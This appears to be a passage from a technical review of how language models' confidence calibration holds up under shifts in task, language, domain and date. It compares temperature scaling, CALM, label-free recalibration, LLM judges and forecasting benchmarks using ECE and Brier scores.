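| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 |

The T fitted to Alpaca helped two models and harmed two. Alpaca differs from the test questions in both subject and type of label. Its labels are the words of written replies, so a T fitted to them reflects how predictable the wording is, which has little to do with how often the model picks the right option letter. The same mismatch put the single T at a disadvantage in Xie and colleagues' comparison.

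CALM beat the borrowed T on three of the four models, but a T fitted with labels from the exam questions beat CALM on all four. That T also left the models' answers unchanged, whereas CALM lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's from 66.8% to 64.5%. For every method, Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE that kept accuracy above 80% of its original level. Their main results contain no proper scoring rule, so it is unclear whether Mistral's new probabilities are better forecasts or only better calibrated.

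On free-form questions, CALM was trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, where it lowered the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067. This comparison did not include scaling with a single temperature. CALM's objective can only lower confidence, so it depends on the model being overconfident on the new task, much as the texture photographs in the previous section built in a general caution.

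### Recalibrating without labels

A new task or language often comes with plenty of questions but no answers marked right or wrong. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) use the model's agreement with itself instead of those marks in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. They ask the model each question twice and record a 1 if the two answers match and a 0 if they don't. One match is weak evidence about a single question, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates how often the model repeats its answer at that score. For example, if the model repeats 70% of its answers with a token probability of 0.9, then 0.9 becomes 0.7. Isotonic regression fits this relation for all scores, and afterwards the system needs only one answer per question.

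The corrected score matches the rate of agreement, which is the rate of right answers only if the model is as consistent as it is accurate. With Y for correctness, A for the model's true rate of repeating the answer and C for the corrected score, Zollo and colleagues bound the error by

$$|\mathbb{E}[Y \mid C] - C| \le |\mathbb{E}[A \mid C] - C| + |\mathbb{E}[Y - A \mid C]|$$

More unlabelled questions shrink the first term but not the second, which is large when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

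They tested nine reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on maths and trivia. When the calibration and test questions came from the same source, the correction cut the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069 and the Brier score from 0.222 to 0.167. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.655 to 0.647, so the whole gain was in calibration. In a second version, a small classifier first learned to predict agreement from the model's hidden states. With five answers per training question, this version raised the AUROC to 0.708 and lowered the Brier score to 0.159.

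Each cell of the next table gives the ECE and then the Brier score after a change of data. The language tests moved between groups of languages, such as Romance and non-Romance, within one set of maths problems. The maths tests moved between two sets of problems, and the trivia tests between three sets of questions.

| Score | New language | New maths set | New trivia set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, no correction | 0.135, 0.169 | 0.101, 0.127 | 0.290, 0.315 |
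| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.081, 0.153 | 0.140, 0.153 | 0.180, 0.257 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.076, 0.139 | 0.095, 0.126 | 0.157, 0.244 |
| Agreement of 100 new samples | 0.045, 0.079 | 0.035, 0.066 | 0.141, 0.184 |

Recalibrating token probabilities still helped after a change of language, but on a new set of maths problems it did worse than no correction. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between the two sets. The learned score held up better, though on the new maths set it was barely better than no correction. These tests used isotonic regression, so they don't show how well a single temperature would have worked.

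The method in the last row has no fitted correction that could go out of date. It measures agreement on the new question itself, which requires 100 extra answers. Even so, its ECE on new trivia sets was 0.141, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer.

Luo and colleagues and Tan and colleagues take confidence from a paired pretrained model. Zollo and colleagues also tried this with their reasoning models and found the resulting confidence poorly calibrated. The method's success with ordinary chat models may therefore not carry over to models that reason at length before answering.

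### Judges that grade other models' answers

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests whether a correction fitted to a judge in one domain works in another. Eight small open judges graded answers to 40 questions in each of eight domains, including school maths, code and summaries. For each answer, the judge wrote a probability that it was right. Each correction was fitted on 24 labelled answers from one domain and tested on 24 from another. Each judge had 56 ordered pairs of domains, which made 448 transfers in total.

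| Correction | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.393 | 0.611 | |
| T from one other domain | 0.267 | 0.281 | 0.611 | 13% |
| T from the seven other domains | 0.251 | 0.271 | 0.611 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from one other domain | 0.362 | 0.371 | 0.588 | 34% |
| T from 16 target labels | 0.243 | 0.254 | 0.611 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from 16 target labels | 0.278 | 0.257 | 0.599 | 12% |

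A temperature fitted on another domain cut the judges' Brier score by more than a third, but the result was still no better than the 0.25 that a judge gets by always assigning 50%. Only the temperature fitted with target labels beat that baseline, by 0.007. The judges were severely overconfident, and their confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from moving their confidence close to 50%.

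This also helps explain why temperature scaling transferred better than Platt scaling. A high temperature moves every score towards 50%, which is never a terrible forecast. Platt scaling has an offset, which carries the old domain's base rate into the new one. In about a fifth of the fits, the slope was nearly zero, so the correction gave almost every answer about the same probability, equal to the share of right answers in the old domain. If that share is 10% in the old domain and 90% in the new one, the Brier score is 0.73.

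The abstract compares temperature scaling fitted with target labels, which has a 9% rate of harm, to Platt scaling fitted on another domain, which has a 34% rate. This comparison mixes the benefit of the labels with the benefit of the method. For temperature scaling alone, the rates are 9% with target labels and 13% when fitted on another domain, and the intervals overlap widely. The sixteen labels probably helped, but less than the abstract suggests.

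Corrections borrowed from another domain tended to harm better judges more. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with a Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another domain made this slightly worse on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels lowered it by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial judge in the study, fitting on another domain raised the Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, while fitting on 16 target labels instead lowered it to 0.180. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* treats this trend as suggestive because it rests on few judges.

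The corrections for shift from the previous section did not help here. A simple classifier could identify a question's domain from its text almost perfectly, which means the source contained no questions resembling the target's. Importance weighting therefore changed nothing. Using unlabelled scores to correct for a new base rate raised the average Brier score to 0.437. Both methods worked in artificial tests built to satisfy their assumptions.

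### What an accuracy gap cannot reveal

The same study proves that comparing the model's accuracy in the two domains can fail completely to reveal a bad transfer. Suppose half of a judge's scores are 25% and half are 75%, and both are calibrated in the source domain, so half of the answers are right. In one target domain, nothing changes. In another, answers scored 25% are right 75% of the time, and answers scored 75% are right 25% of the time. Half of the answers are still right in both target domains, so the accuracy gap from the source is zero in each, but the calibration error is zero in the first and 0.5 in the second.

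The average calibration error is at least the difference between the average score and the accuracy. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on new data while the average corrected score falls only from 80% to 75%, the error is at least 15 points. A large drop in accuracy doesn't by itself prove that calibration got worse, because the scores may have fallen too. If the average score also falls to 60%, the lower bound is zero, and the correction may or may not be sound.

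In the 448 transfers, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers written by a second model, it was 0.09. The judge's uncorrected Brier score on the 16 labelled target answers was a better warning sign, and predicted the error after correction for both sets of answers.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* also turns the bound into a formal test that rejects a correction when the bound puts its error above a chosen limit. To be safe, the test has to allow for sampling error in every average it uses, which makes it very weak. Even with 1,024 labels, it rejected only 13% of the bad corrections in simulation. Anyone with target labels would do better to fit a temperature with them.

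### Questions about events after the training cutoff

Forecasting questions are the clearest case of a changed date, because a model can't have memorized an outcome that came after its training data ended. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models 3,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for news. On questions settled from the end of June 2025 onward, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved "yes" would have scored about 0.216. The smaller of two Qwen2.5 models did worse than that, and the larger did about equally well.

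Li and colleagues used Murphy's decomposition for Anthropic's Opus model. In this decomposition, the Brier score equals the calibration loss plus the loss of the best constant forecast, minus resolution, which measures discrimination.

| Opus | Calibration loss | Best constant forecast | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions settled by the end of 2024 | 0.023 | 0.233 | 0.048 | 0.207 |
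| Questions settled from the end of June 2025 | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.034 | 0.193 |

On the later questions, the model separated "yes" from "no" less well but was better calibrated. The intervals for the two periods overlap, so neither change is certain. If the pattern is real, the model had less information about the later events and gave less extreme probabilities, as a good forecaster should. The total Brier score still improved, mainly because the later outcomes were less evenly split between "yes" and "no".

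About 480 of the later questions put to Claude Sonnet 4.6 were settled before its training cutoff, so its results mix memory with forecasting. This problem affects the two Opus models much less.

Asking a second model would also help less on new events. The correlation between the errors of the four Claude models rose from 0.53 on the earlier questions to 0.75 on the later ones, so disagreement among models from the same developer is a less reliable warning of error.

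*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from another market, Kalshi, all settled after October 1, 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had an ECE of 0.120 and a Brier score of 0.227, compared with 0.24 for a constant forecast of 40%. GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.395 and a Brier score of 0.433, which would make it very overconfident.

The GPT-5.2 figure is doubtful. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave only one probability below 50%, yet 65% of its answers were right on questions where only 40% of the outcomes were "yes". It must have often answered "no" and then given a high probability, so the number was probably its confidence in its own answer. If so, its average confidence was 80% and its accuracy 65%, which makes it overconfident by 15 points. Temperature scaling can't correct this misreading,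 because 90% has to become 10% after a "no" but stay at 90% after a "yes".

Claude Opus 4.5 used the whole scale, so Nel's reliability table shows roughly what rescaling could achieve. Its ten bins imply a calibration loss of about 0.020, though chance alone would produce about 0.007 of that with so few questions. Applying T = 2 to the average score in each bin lowers the loss to about 0.012, and adding an offset of −0.3 to the log-odds lowers it to about 0.008. These reductions are somewhat optimistic because the temperature and offset were chosen to suit the same 300 questions. The resolution is about 0.034, as it was for Opus on Polymarket, and T = 2 does not change it. Even a perfect correction would therefore leave a Brier score of about 0.207.

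Forecasts can also be overconfident at only one end of the scale. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated up to probabilities of about 70%, above which its accuracy dropped sharply. A temperature high enough to correct the high probabilities would miscalibrate the low ones, because it moves 10% and 90% equally far towards 50%. Isotonic regression could lower only the high probabilities, given enough questions with known outcomes.

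Li and colleagues cite earlier systems by Halawi and colleagues (2024) that search for relevant news before forecasting and are almost as well calibrated as human crowds. Search can also improve discrimination, because it supplies facts about the individual event.

### Newer models and hard questions

More accurate models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) gave 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Some questions required careful calculation or recalling a particular word from a book. Others were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

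| Who answered | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Guessing at random and stating 25% | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank calibration by the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% for every answer would have scored 0.143. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, for which the same constant strategy scores 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore cut the Brier score roughly in half, while Gemini's cut it by 28%. The two scores are nearly equal because the model knew more answers and the person was better at knowing which answers were right.

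Larger models had lower Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than models from Google's previous generation. On Polymarket, Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly but significantly higher Brier score than Opus 4.1. Models' probabilities have therefore not improved steadily as their accuracy has increased, at least up to these models, which already have successors.

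The direction of the error also depends on difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. On ConfidenceBench, the better models were underconfident even about the unknowable questions, because they stated 25% confidence and guessed right more often than that.

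When a model is underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, a temperature fitted to one task can make calibration worse on another. Suppose a model gives every answer a score of 85%, and 95% of its answers are right on an easy task but only 55% on a hard one. The temperature that fits the hard task is about 8.6, which lowers the score to 55%. On the easy task, the same temperature increases the calibration error from 10 points to 40.

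### What a few new labels can repair

When the score is simply too high or too low on a new task, a few labels from that task are usually enough to correct it. Estimating a single level from n labels adds roughly p(1 − p)/n to the Brier score, where p is the share of right answers. With 16 labels and p near 50%, that is about 0.016, the same loss as a score that is off by 12.5 points everywhere. The small judges had an average calibration error of 39 points, so 16 labels removed far more error than they added. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts had a true calibration loss of perhaps 0.013, so correcting them with 16 settled questions would probably add more error than it removed. With 100 questions, the added error would be only 0.0024.

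In the CALM experiments, a temperature fitted with exam labels brought the ECE below 0.06 on all four models, so the failures on exam questions were mostly due to missing labels. With one-example prompts, even a temperature fitted with labels for those prompts left an ECE of 0.197 on film reviews, because the correction had the wrong form.

Calibration can correct for differences between tasks only if the system can tell the tasks apart. In the example with the easy and the hard task, labels from each task give the correct scores, 95% and 55%. But if equal numbers of questions from both arrive mixed together, a correction that uses only the score has to give them all 75%. Separate scores require a way to recognize the kind of question. Thermometer does this for whole tasks, and P(IK) got better at it after training on more tasks.

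Within a task, using more labels to fit the same correction soon stops helping. Opus's forecasts after June 2025 had a Brier score of 0.193, and perfect recalibration would have lowered it only to 0.181. To lower it further, the forecasts would have to distinguish better between individual events, which would require either better use of the information the model already has or access to the news it missed.
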